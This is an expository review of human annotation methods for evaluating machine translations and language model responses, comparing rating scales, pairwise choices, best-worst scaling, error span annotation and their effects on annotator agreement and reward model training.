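| Uses only the ends | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second and third annotators never give a response the same score, and their quadratic-weighted kappa is only 0.36. But if they compared the responses side by side, they would choose the same winner in all ten possible pairs. Researchers can partly correct for differences in how annotators use the scale by subtracting each annotator's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores, but this won't recover the differences between the three responses that the second annotator scored 3.

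An annotator's own standards can also drift. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that people may reinterpret a range of the scale after seeing more examples. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were, from −4 to 4, and showed them 180 of the terms twice. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. The ratings differed more often as the gap between them increased from minutes to days.

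Drift in annotators' standards is especially harmful if they see all of one model's responses before another's, because the drift will then look like a difference between the models. Shuffling the responses turns most of that bias into random noise.

### How WMT changed its format

WMT is a yearly evaluation in which research groups submit machine translation systems and people judge the translations. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces its rating formats back to the first edition in 2006. That year, annotators gave each translation separate scores from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept) and fluency.

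In 2008, WMT switched to relative ranking, in which annotators put several translations of the same sentence in order. Kocmi and colleagues say it switched because ranking took less effort and annotators agreed more. In the 2007 evaluation, which tried both formats, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, compared with 0.37 for ranking.

Part of that gain comes from the statistic, because plain kappa heavily penalises near misses on a five-point scale. The 2007 figures therefore don't show that people judged translations more consistently when they ranked them.

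Ranking doesn't show whether the best translation is any good, and it makes a system look worse than it is if annotators happen to compare it mainly with strong systems. In 2017, WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which annotators score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Agreement figures from before and after this change aren't directly comparable, because a kappa for rankings and a correlation between scores measure different things.

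Direct assessment produced noisy scores, so WMT needed many of them to tell systems apart. In 2022, the organisers added more descriptive labels to the scale. Kocmi and colleagues report that this increased agreement, but they also argue that annotators using this format gave too much weight to fluency and too little to meaning. They cite the 2023 results, in which professional human translations came first in only two of eight language pairs. That evidence is weaker now, because in 2025, with a newer format, human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, so by then the best systems often matched or beat them.

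The main alternative to an overall score was for trained experts to mark and classify every error. In the usual version of this method, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a formula calculates the score:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per passage as direct assessment. The MQM formula also gives longer texts lower scores at the same error rate. A translation with two major errors scores −10, while a translation of a source text twice as long with four major errors scores −20.

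Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. Annotators highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the highlights still visible. Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and a human translator. ESA put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's existing MQM labels. New MQM labels matched the existing ones equally often, and direct assessment matched them noticeably less often. WMT introduced ESA in its 2024 edition, which Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) describe in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

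Annotators agreed much less about the errors themselves. One group using ESA marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00. For MQM, the counts were 0.53 in the new round and 3.37 in WMT's original labels. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators found 90% of the errors in WMT's ESA labels, but those labels included only 21% of the errors the translators found. Two formats can therefore rank systems almost identically even when their annotators disagree about what is wrong with each translation.

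### Agreement under the current WMT format

WMT used ESA for most language pairs in 2025 and MQM for two. Each annotator also completed a fixed set of shared items, which the organisers used to measure agreement. The correlations between annotators varied enormously:

| English into | Annotators | Highest and lowest system averages | Correlation between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 78.5 and 0.9 | 0.96 |
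| Bhojpuri | 4 | 94.9 and 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 87.5 and 10.5 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 90.3 and 79.8 | 0.64 |
| Japanese | 40 | 89.2 and 67.8 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 39 | 88.4 and 70.5 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 9.8 and 0.5 | 0.17 |

The format was the same throughout, so it can't explain the differences. They more likely come from how much the translations varied in quality. Many systems wrote standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian, and annotators could easily agree that those translations deserved very low scores. Nearly all the Maasai translations were bad, so there was little variation to agree about. The size of the annotator pool probably matters too. Ukrainian doesn't fit the pattern very well. Still, a correlation of 0.96 in one project and 0.23 in another needn't mean that one used a better scale than the other.

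In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested two further changes on English-to-Japanese translations. They first kept one translation on screen but replaced the continuous slider with steps of 5%, described each part of the scale, and added clearer instructions and a tutorial. The average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The annotators liked the steps and descriptions but took about 11% longer per passage. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the experiment can't show which one helped.

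In a second, larger experiment, Zouhar and colleagues showed annotators one to four translations of the same document at once. Annotators still scored each translation separately:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Gap between annotators | Gap when the same annotator repeats an item | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
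| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

They recommend showing three translations at once, which saved 31% of the time and gave the smallest gap between annotators. Annotators saved some of that time by marking fewer errors. The gap may also have shrunk partly because all the scores moved closer together, which reduces disagreements even if annotators are no better at telling good translations from bad ones. The best and worst systems' average scores were 22.4 points apart with one translation on screen but only 18.7 points apart with three, a fall of 17%, while the gap between annotators fell by 15%. An ICC would help to separate the effect of narrower scores from a real improvement in agreement.

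Contrastive evaluation was one of the largest changes WMT (2026) announced for its 2026 edition. WMT calls the results contrastive ESA scores in its description of a related task on automatic metrics, so after 20 years the official format appears to combine a comparison with separate ratings.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling is another way to compare several items at once. Annotators see four items and choose the best and the worst. If they choose A as best and D as worst, those two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. Each item appears in several different groups of four, and its score is

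score = share of appearances chosen as best − share chosen as worst

Annotators can't avoid the ends of a scale in this format because there is no scale.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on the same 3,207 words and phrases, collecting 20 annotations per term in each format. They randomly split the annotations into halves, scored every term from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three annotations per term in each half, while the rating scale needed ten.

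The advantage was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and only 0.17 for ratings. People may find it hard to decide whether "nothing wrong" is a 1 or a 2, but easier to see that it is less positive than "wonderful".

However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted each group of four as one annotation, even though annotators had to read four terms and make two choices. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of another task in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. If that ratio applied here, three best-worst annotations would take as long as 13.5 ratings, so the rating scale would reach 0.95 sooner. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment shows that best-worst scaling yields more information per question, but not that it yields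 more per hour of work.

### Sliders, points and blank lines

Han and colleagues wanted a format that was cheaper than best-worst scaling but gave similar results. They asked crowdworkers how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were, and collected ten annotations per review in each format. Annotators used a seven-point scale, a slider, or a blank line they clicked on. In a second version of each format, they answered separate questions about positive and negative feelings.

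| Format | ICC, one annotator | Correlation of average score with the reviewer's star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Seven points | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.877 |
| Seven points, two questions | 0.60 | 0.828 |
| Slider, two questions | 0.65 | 0.872 |
| Blank line, two questions | 0.65 | 0.879 |

The slider and the seven-point scale tied on both measures, which fits Lozano and colleagues' finding that adding options beyond seven improves little. The blank line was less reliable with a single annotator but almost as good when ten annotators' ratings were averaged.

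Han and colleagues compared these formats with best-worst scaling, which they used repeatedly to sort a larger set of reviews. Each round split every group into a lower, middle and upper part, so three rounds produced 27 ordered groups. With only one annotation per review, slider scores matched this order most closely. The slider was also the fastest format, and Han and colleagues recommend it for large projects.

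They then used the slider to collect ratings of chatbot replies to short conversations, mostly from systems released around 2020. The correlation between annotators was only about 0.3, which isn't directly comparable with an ICC of 0.74, but the drop is too large to ignore. Most people can tell whether a customer liked a product, but their judgments of a reply's quality depend much more on what they value.

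### Comparative judgement in schools

Schools have tried side-by-side choices for the harder task of marking essays and other long pieces of work. In comparative judgement, teachers see two pieces at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns their choices into scores. Adaptive versions save time by pairing pieces whose scores so far are similar, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals very little. Studies of adaptive comparative judgement have reported reliabilities above 0.9, which would be very high for essay marking.

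Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment argued that choosing pairs adaptively inflates this figure. For example, suppose all the essays are equally good and teachers choose by tossing a coin. One essay wins three of its first four comparisons against average opponents, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score of 1.1, where the average is 0. It then wins two of its next four.

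- If the new opponents are also average, the essay has won five of eight comparisons, and its score falls to 0.5.
- If an adaptive system picks opponents that also have scores of 1.1, winning half of the comparisons is just what the model expects. The essay's score stays at 1.1.

Adaptive pairing therefore keeps essays whose early scores were too high or too low by chance from getting the later results that would have pulled those scores back towards the average. The scores stay spread out, and the usual reliability formula treats that spread as real differences between essays. A fairer test would divide the teachers into two groups, run the whole process separately in each and correlate the two sets of scores. Any leaderboard that uses AI models' current scores to choose which ones to compare could have the same problem.

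### Applying the findings to long model responses

The results on scale length should carry over fairly well to preference labels, because a two-point scale discards information whatever people are judging. The findings about habits should also carry over, because the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, who differed greatly in how often they gave extreme scores, had the same habits as survey respondents.

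The case for best-worst scaling is weaker. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's annotators could read four terms at a glance, but four 500-word responses total 2,000 words, and annotators would have to remember the first while reading the last. Zouhar and colleagues asked six professional translators, who were working with documents of at most four paragraphs, how many translations they could handle at once. Two said two translations, three said three, and one said four.

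Marking errors before giving a score looks more promising for long responses, because it makes annotators examine the details first. It is easier in translation, though, where annotators can check every sentence against the source. Even there, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which used WMT's 2025 data, found low agreement on omitted text for both people and language models. A request for a five-day surfing itinerary has no source text, so annotators would first have to agree on what a complete itinerary should include.

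## Experiments that compare separate ratings with side-by-side choices

Developers usually train reward models on side-by-side choices, partly because they assume people make these choices more reliably than they give scores. When researchers collected both kinds of label for the same items, annotators agreed only modestly more, if at all, on side-by-side choices. The two formats also often gave different results for the same pair, but it's hard to tell how much of that comes from the formats and how much from noisy annotators.

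### The case for each format

An annotator has to decide what a 3 means and stick to it for the whole project to score responses consistently, but only needs to look at two responses to choose between them. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) made this argument in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* after analysing 3,608 conversations between Amazon customers and a chatbot. Customers said on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again, and 44% of them gave a 5. An expert who reviewed 50 of those top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a 4 or lower.

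Two researchers then compared 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make them more likely to come back. Their agreement was very high for this kind of judgment, with a kappa of 0.83. However, Liang and colleagues didn't report how well the same two people agreed when rating conversations one at a time, so we can't conclude from the kappa that comparing was easier. The researchers' choices contradicted the customers' ratings in 45% of pairs when the ratings were one point apart, and in 16% when they were four points apart. Some of that conflict may have arisen because the customers had taken part in the conversations, while the researchers had to imagine doing so.

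Separate ratings record absolute quality and also require fewer judgments, because five responses to a prompt need five ratings but form ten pairs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had the language model GPT-3.5 judge five responses to each of about 5,200 prompts. The ratings cost $150 and the side-by-side choices cost $600, partly because the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

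A response rated alone also can't gain or lose from comparison with another answer. This matters at least for model judges. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, distracting rewrites changed these judges' side-by-side choices far more often than their separate scores.

### Ratings and choices from different annotators

Bansal and colleagues also collected both kinds of label from people. They recruited two groups of 13 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. One group rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the other compared two responses and chose a winner or "equal". Both groups received the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment. The researchers used 500 pairs of responses, all written by the small model Alpaca-7B, and had four workers judge each item.

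To compare the formats, they combined the labels of three workers per item and turned the ratings into preferences, so that the response with the higher rating won. These are the results as percentages of all pairs:

| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

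Separate ratings and side-by-side choices gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs, so Bansal and colleagues reported that the two formats disagreed on about 60%. Most of those disagreements involved a tie, with one format producing "equal" and the other a winner in 45% of all pairs. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both picked a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

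That agreement is still weak. We would expect 33% of pairs to match by chance, given how often each format produced each result, so kappa is only 0.11.

How the researchers combined labels may have created some of the mismatches. When they measured agreement between annotators, they averaged three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. The large number of rating ties suggests they did the same here. If so, two responses averaging 4.67 and 5.33 would tie at 5, while two averaging 5.33 and 5.67 would get a 5 and a 6. The smaller gap would then count as a preference and the larger one would not.

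A bigger problem is that annotators disagreed a lot even when they used the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared the fourth worker's choice with the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one of the two was "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The 40.6% match between formats doesn't include half credit. With it, the match rises to 63.1%. By this measure, the two formats matched each other about as well as annotators using the choice format did.

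Neither figure is far above the roughly 55% expected by chance. The match between formats should have been easier to achieve, because it compares two combined labels, while the agreement figure compares a combined label with one person's answer. Switching formats may therefore have added some disagreement, but the labels were already too noisy for the experiment to show how much.

Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that annotators pay attention to different qualities in each format. They asked annotators to explain a few of their answers. In one pair, those who compared the responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated it alone penalised it for its density. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with denser responses getting higher ratings, so these examples don't establish a general rule. The researchers found that the two responses' ratings were closer together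 in pairs where the formats conflicted. Noise would also produce this pattern, since small differences are easier to reverse.

In a third format, annotators saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the separate ratings in 58% of pairs. Both formats used the same scale, so the number of options can't explain the difference. Either seeing the other response changed how people rated, or the ratings would have varied even if the format had stayed the same. Collecting the separate ratings twice, from new annotators each time, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

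GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the choices, so differences between annotators don't affect its results. Its ratings and choices matched on 42% of about 42,000 pairs and favored opposite responses on 9%. But the researchers recorded a choice as "equal" whenever the model changed it after they swapped the order of the responses, and 47% of choices were recorded as "equal". Much of the mismatch could therefore come from the model's sensitivity to order.

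### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

In the HelpSteer2 data, by contrast, ratings and choices agreed closely. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses to a prompt and then choose between them on the graded scale. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When annotators judged one response much better, their ratings differed by three or four points in 93.4% of cases.

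Annotators preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Only about 27% of all pairs had equal ratings, so these cases make up about 12% of the data. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the ratings differed but the combined preference was zero. The graded scale had no tie option, so zeros appeared only when annotators' preferences roughly cancelled out. In total, about 20% of pairs were tied in one format but not the other, compared with 45% in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

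Several features of the HelpSteer2 procedure made its ratings and preferences more likely to agree. Annotators could compare the responses while rating them, so the ratings weren't fully separate. They also chose between the responses immediately afterwards, and someone who has just entered a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the response with the 2. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed the pairs where even those varied widely. Their responses also came from models of different strengths, while Bansal and colleagues compared responses from a single model, which were probably harder to tell apart.

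The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that people who compare two responses can express nearly the same opinion in either format, but not that a developer could switch formats, hire new annotators and get the same labels.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used a design between these two. They recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with two students judging each item. Each student rated responses individually from 1 to 5 and also compared the same responses in pairs, at a different time and in a different order. In the comparison, they could choose A, B or neither, and say whether the winner was a little or much better.

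The same student's ratings and choices gave the same result for 60% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.50. Here are the three studies together:

| Study | Who gave the two labels | Same result | Tied in one format only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Different groups | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Same people, at different times | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same people, one after the other | At most 80% | 20% | Not reported |

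Separate ratings and side-by-side choices agree more when they are collected under more similar circumstances. We would expect this if much of the mismatch comes from differences between people and between one person's judgments on different days. But the studies also used different responses, rating scales and tie options, which could also explain some of the pattern. In addition, Dsouza and Kovatchev compared individual students' labels, while the other two studies combined labels from several people.

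Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. This is possible, but the students didn't repeat either task in the same format. A 60% match between formats would be unsurprising if students who compared the same pair twice would make the same choice only 65% of the time, but if they would do so 90% of the time, the format would clearly matter.

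### Effects on comparisons between models

The difference between formats could still matter when comparing models to find the better one. To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its side-by-side choices. They generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts with Alpaca-7B and used each reward model to select the best answer to each prompt. Human annotators then compared the selected answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

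When annotators compared the answers side by side, a randomly selected Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. The rating-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and the choice-trained one raised it to 45.1%. In a second evaluation, annotators rated every answer separately, and the answer with the higher rating won. These are the gains over random selection, in percentage points:

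| Reward model used to select answers | Gain under human choices | Gain under human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Trained on choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

A developer who evaluated the two reward models with human choices would conclude that the one trained on choices was about twice as useful as the one trained on ratings. With human ratings, the two would look about the same. According to Bansal and colleagues, each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on the same kind of label.

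The human ratings provide very little evidence for that. With 553 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about four points in either direction, and the difference was only 0.7 points. The choice-trained reward model's large advantage under human choices is more convincing. It shrank by 6.6 points when annotators used ratings instead. The margin of error on that change could be as large as eight points, but it should be smaller because every condition used the same prompts. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-3.5 did the evaluation, and when they changed the reward model or the way they used it to improve Alpaca, which makes a chance result less likely.

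Extra ties in the ratings are unlikely to explain the pattern on their own. Ties would shrink both gains by a similar proportion, but one gain fell by more than half and the other barely changed.

Wang and colleagues found little difference between formats when they trained reward models on the HelpSteer2 labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two responses a higher score. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0. The best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7 when training used the strength of each preference, and 91.5 when it didn't. A model trained first on ratings and then on preferences with their strengths scored 93.7, so each format seems to have added some useful information.

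These results are consistent with the Alpaca experiment. Wang and colleagues varied the training labels but not the evaluation format, because RewardBench has fixed correct answers. Their ratings and preferences were also much more alike than those in the Alpaca experiment. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues got comparatively poor results when they trained on preferences converted from ratings. Developers who need side-by-side labels may therefore do better to collect them directly, even when they already have ratings for the same responses.

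### Which format annotators agree on more

Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment gives the most direct answer for text, because the same students judged the same responses in both formats:

| Measure | Separate ratings | Side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-weighted kappa, with strength | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Two students gave the same result (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for that result | 0.38 | 0.40 |
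| Two students preferred opposite responses | 14% | 19% |

The first row compares different tasks, which may explain why it seems to favour ratings. Students who rated single responses could agree that some prompts had produced two bad answers and others two good ones. This raises agreement on ratings but doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt. The other rows are fairer because they convert the ratings into preferences first.

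On that basis, the formats were almost equal. Students gave the same result five percentage points more often when they made a direct choice, which is about the largest difference we would expect from chance with 720 pairs. They also contradicted each other more often when choosing directly, because they had fewer ties. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the students may have disagreed about what they were judging in both formats. A clearer definition could raise agreement and might help one format more than the other.

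The students also disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' answers differed by at least three points, and found an overlap of only 0.25 between the ambiguous items in the two formats, where 1 would mean identical sets. They infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. But with only two students per item, a large disagreement could easily be due to chance. Even if the same items were difficult in both formats, two students would often agree by chance on a difficult item in one of them. More annotators per item would make this result much easier to interpret.

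Side-by-side choices did better in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of expert aesthetic judgments of Chinese paintings. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings available to show what each score meant. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of paintings of each kind, with ties allowed.

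The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement among the experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. But each expert compared each painting with others about 24 times and rated it only once on each quality. The additional judgments would make the rankings from choices more stable, as averaging several annotators does, even if each choice were no more reliable than a rating.

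For a fairer test, the study also converted the ratings into preferences for the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose directly and on 28.7% when their ratings were converted. Direct choices had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The advantage is much smaller than many people would expect from a format that doesn't depend on how each expert uses a rating scale. Some of it may come from familiarity, because every expert had already studied the paintings before comparing them.

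The comparisons also took about 108 hours of the experts' time, while the ratings took only about 7. An expert spent an average of roughly 42 seconds on each pair and 34 seconds on each painting, so nearly all the extra time came from the number of pairs.

Ratings were the better use of time in this study, even though people agreed more on each choice. The correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for ratings. If we treat these correlations as reliabilities, the earlier formula for averaging annotators gives about 0.77 for the average of two experts' ratings. Two experts could rate all 50 paintings of one kind in just under an hour combined, while one expert needed about seven hours to make the comparisons. Comparing fewer pairs would narrow this time gap, and a check with a model's choices suggested that the rankings would have changed little.

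The finding about agreement may also hold for text, because direct choices avoid differences in how people use a rating scale. The advantage may not be as large, though, because an expert can look back and forth between two paintings in seconds, which isn't possible with two long answers. A careful annotator can also check facts and whether instructions were followed one answer at a time. The students' results, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38, are a better guide to text, although the students had less experience in their task than the painting specialists had in theirs.

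The size of the advantage also depends on what raters are judging. Direct choices helped the painting experts most when they judged overall quality and artistic conception, and least when they judged colour. Helpfulness is also a broad judgment, so comparisons may help more with it than with a narrow criterion.

In one pilot, annotators agreed less on side-by-side choices than on yes-or-no questions. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations between people and chatbots to test how well language models respond to emotions. In the pilot, three annotators read seven of the conversations and tried to predict how the original participants had judged the chatbot's replies. The annotators agreed with each other on 74.6% of the yes-or-no questions, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51 for the three pairs of annotators. For side-by-side choices, agreement was 57.6% and the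 kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.23.

However, the side-by-side questions, such as "Which feels more supportive?", were much broader than the yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no questions were about particular behaviours, such as including a follow-up question or sounding too clinical, and annotators had to predict whether the participant wanted each behaviour in a reply. Annotators could also agree on many of these answers without understanding the conversation very well, because most people would want a chatbot to acknowledge their feelings and wouldn't want it to use alarmist language. Lubrano and colleagues calculated kappa across many such questions, so this common knowledge probably raised it.

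The result shows that people don't always agree more when they compare responses, but it doesn't show that a yes-or-no format would improve agreement on helpfulness. To test that, researchers would need to ask the same annotators both whether each reply was supportive and which reply was more supportive, using many more than seven conversations.

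## Experiments that change the number of answer options

Very few studies of model outputs have changed the number of answer options while keeping the question the same. The closest studies suggest that adding options affects agreement less than the choice of statistic does, and that graded answers help identify weak preferences.

### Arguments for few answers and for many

hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), written for engineers who test products built on language models, argues for yes-or-no answers. Annotators draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places, and they often pick the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision. A yes-or-no question forces them to decide, and they decide faster because they don't debate neighbouring scores. To track gradual progress, an engineer can count several yes-or-no checks, such as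 how many of five expected facts a response includes.

If annotators use the scale consistently, detecting a difference takes fewer ratings than yes-or-no answers, contrary to another of the article's claims. In the earlier calculation, two levels kept 64% of the variation in an annotator's private judgments and five levels kept 89%. An engineer would therefore need about 40% more yes-or-no answers than five-level ratings to detect the same small difference between two models.

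Broukhim and colleagues recommend graded answers for audio, mainly because people have to hear the responses one after the other, and the order affects their judgments. Their annotators scored the second response 2.6 points higher on a 100-point slider. A researcher can subtract this bias from slider scores, but can't tell which two-way choices it changed. A researcher can still estimate the average bias from many such choices by adding a term for presentation order to the Bradley-Terry model. Broukhim and colleagues also note that a two-way choice doesn't record how strong a preference is.

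A slider also shows which cases are borderline, whereas a forced choice records a winner even when the annotator sees a tie. When annotators called two responses a tie, the slider scores they gave them differed by 3.3 points on average, compared with 41.7 points when they picked a winner.

### Sliders and choices for the same responses

Those figures come from an experiment with 100 prompts and two responses to each. Broukhim and colleagues took them from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. Half of the annotators read the responses and half listened to them. Each annotator judged 20 pairs, one response at a time, and scored each response from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) on a slider that hid the number. They then picked A, B or a tie. About nine people judged each response:

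| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| ICC of slider scores, one annotator | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ICC of slider scores, average of about nine | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Alpha, slider scores (95% interval) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.39) |
| Alpha, A/tie/B as ordered answers (95% interval) | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.27) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |

For text, the three-way choices had almost the same alpha as the hundred-point slider scores, but for audio they had only half the alpha.

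The two alphas also measure agreement on different items, since the slider alpha covers 200 separate responses and the choice alpha covers 100 pairs. As in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, differences between prompts and between lenient and strict annotators affect only the scores for separate responses. For a fairer comparison, researchers could subtract one slider score from the other in each pair and calculate alpha for the differences. Even then, the scores and choices wouldn't be independent, because annotators made each choice after scoring both responses.

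Averaging nine annotators' ratings made the score for each response fairly reliable, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable choice between two responses. Broukhim and colleagues used the averages to pick a winner for each prompt, and readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. They attribute the mismatch to real differences between reading and listening. Some of it could also be noise, because differences between prompts raise the ICC, and two responses to the same prompt may be much closer in quality than responses to different prompts.

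### Recording strength as well as direction

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, collected many more judgments per pair. They had two language models design mobile app screens from 100 written descriptions, with four designs for each, and asked 20 people to compare the same 600 pairs. Annotators could answer "better" or "much better" for either screen, with no option for a tie. The researchers then measured agreement in several ways:

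| How the researchers treated the answers | Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 62.4% | 0.248 |
| Four ordered options | Not reported | 0.265 |
| Four unordered options | 38.6% | 0.104 |

The first two coefficients are nearly equal, so recording the strength of preference had little effect on agreement. The third is far lower because it counts "better" and "much better" for the same screen as a complete disagreement. All three were calculated from the same clicks, and nobody used a version with two buttons, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen differently, or faster, with fewer options.

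The extra options should have raised alpha by more than this. Under the earlier formula for forced choices, 62.4% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.38 between two annotators' private judgments. If all annotators had chosen "much better" equally often, alpha for the four ordered options would have been about 0.33. But the share of "much better" answers ranged from under 1% for one annotator to 94% for another, and these differences seem to have cancelled out most of the benefit of the extra options.

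The strength labels were still informative. Strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for weak ones. If the majority includes the annotator's own vote, random choices would match it about 59% of the time, so weak choices would be only about 8 points above chance.

Part of this difference comes from the pairs themselves. Annotators agreed most about forms, where two people picked the same winner 72% of the time, and they also said "much better" most often there. Across 20 types of screen, agreement and the share of strong choices correlated at 0.77. A developer could therefore give weak choices less weight in training, as Wang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2-Preference. It would make sense to correct first for how readily each person says "much better".

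### Wider numerical scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included chatbot answers, news summaries, toxic statements and pairs of sentences to judge for similarity. Every student used all three scales, in random order, in sessions about a week or more apart. Six language models also scored the items.

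The researchers reported the reliability of the 12-person average. The Spearman-Brown formula also lets us work backwards to the reliability of one annotator:

| Scale | ICC, average of 12 people | ICC, one person (calculated) | ICC between human and model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The 0-to-10 scale came last on each measure, though it's hard to see why it would be worse than both a shorter scale and a longer one. The drop in human reliability also came almost entirely from the six men. The ICC of their average fell from 0.904 on the shortest scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the women's stayed at 0.93. One or two people who used the 0-to-10 scale unusually could have caused the drop.

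The best scale also varied by task. For chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the reliability of one annotator works out at 0.43 on the shortest scale, 0.42 on the middle one and 0.34 on the longest. For news summaries, it rises with scale length, from 0.53 to 0.58 to 0.68. Each task had only 25 items, so neither trend is strong evidence.

The researchers favour the 0-to-5 scale because human and model averages matched most closely on it. But its lead over the 0-to-100 scale is tiny for a sample of 150 items, and on MT-Bench the 0-to-10 scale gave the closest match. The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of the number of options. The MT-Bench instructions, for example, allowed one decimal place, which gives even a 0-to-5 scale 51 possible answers.

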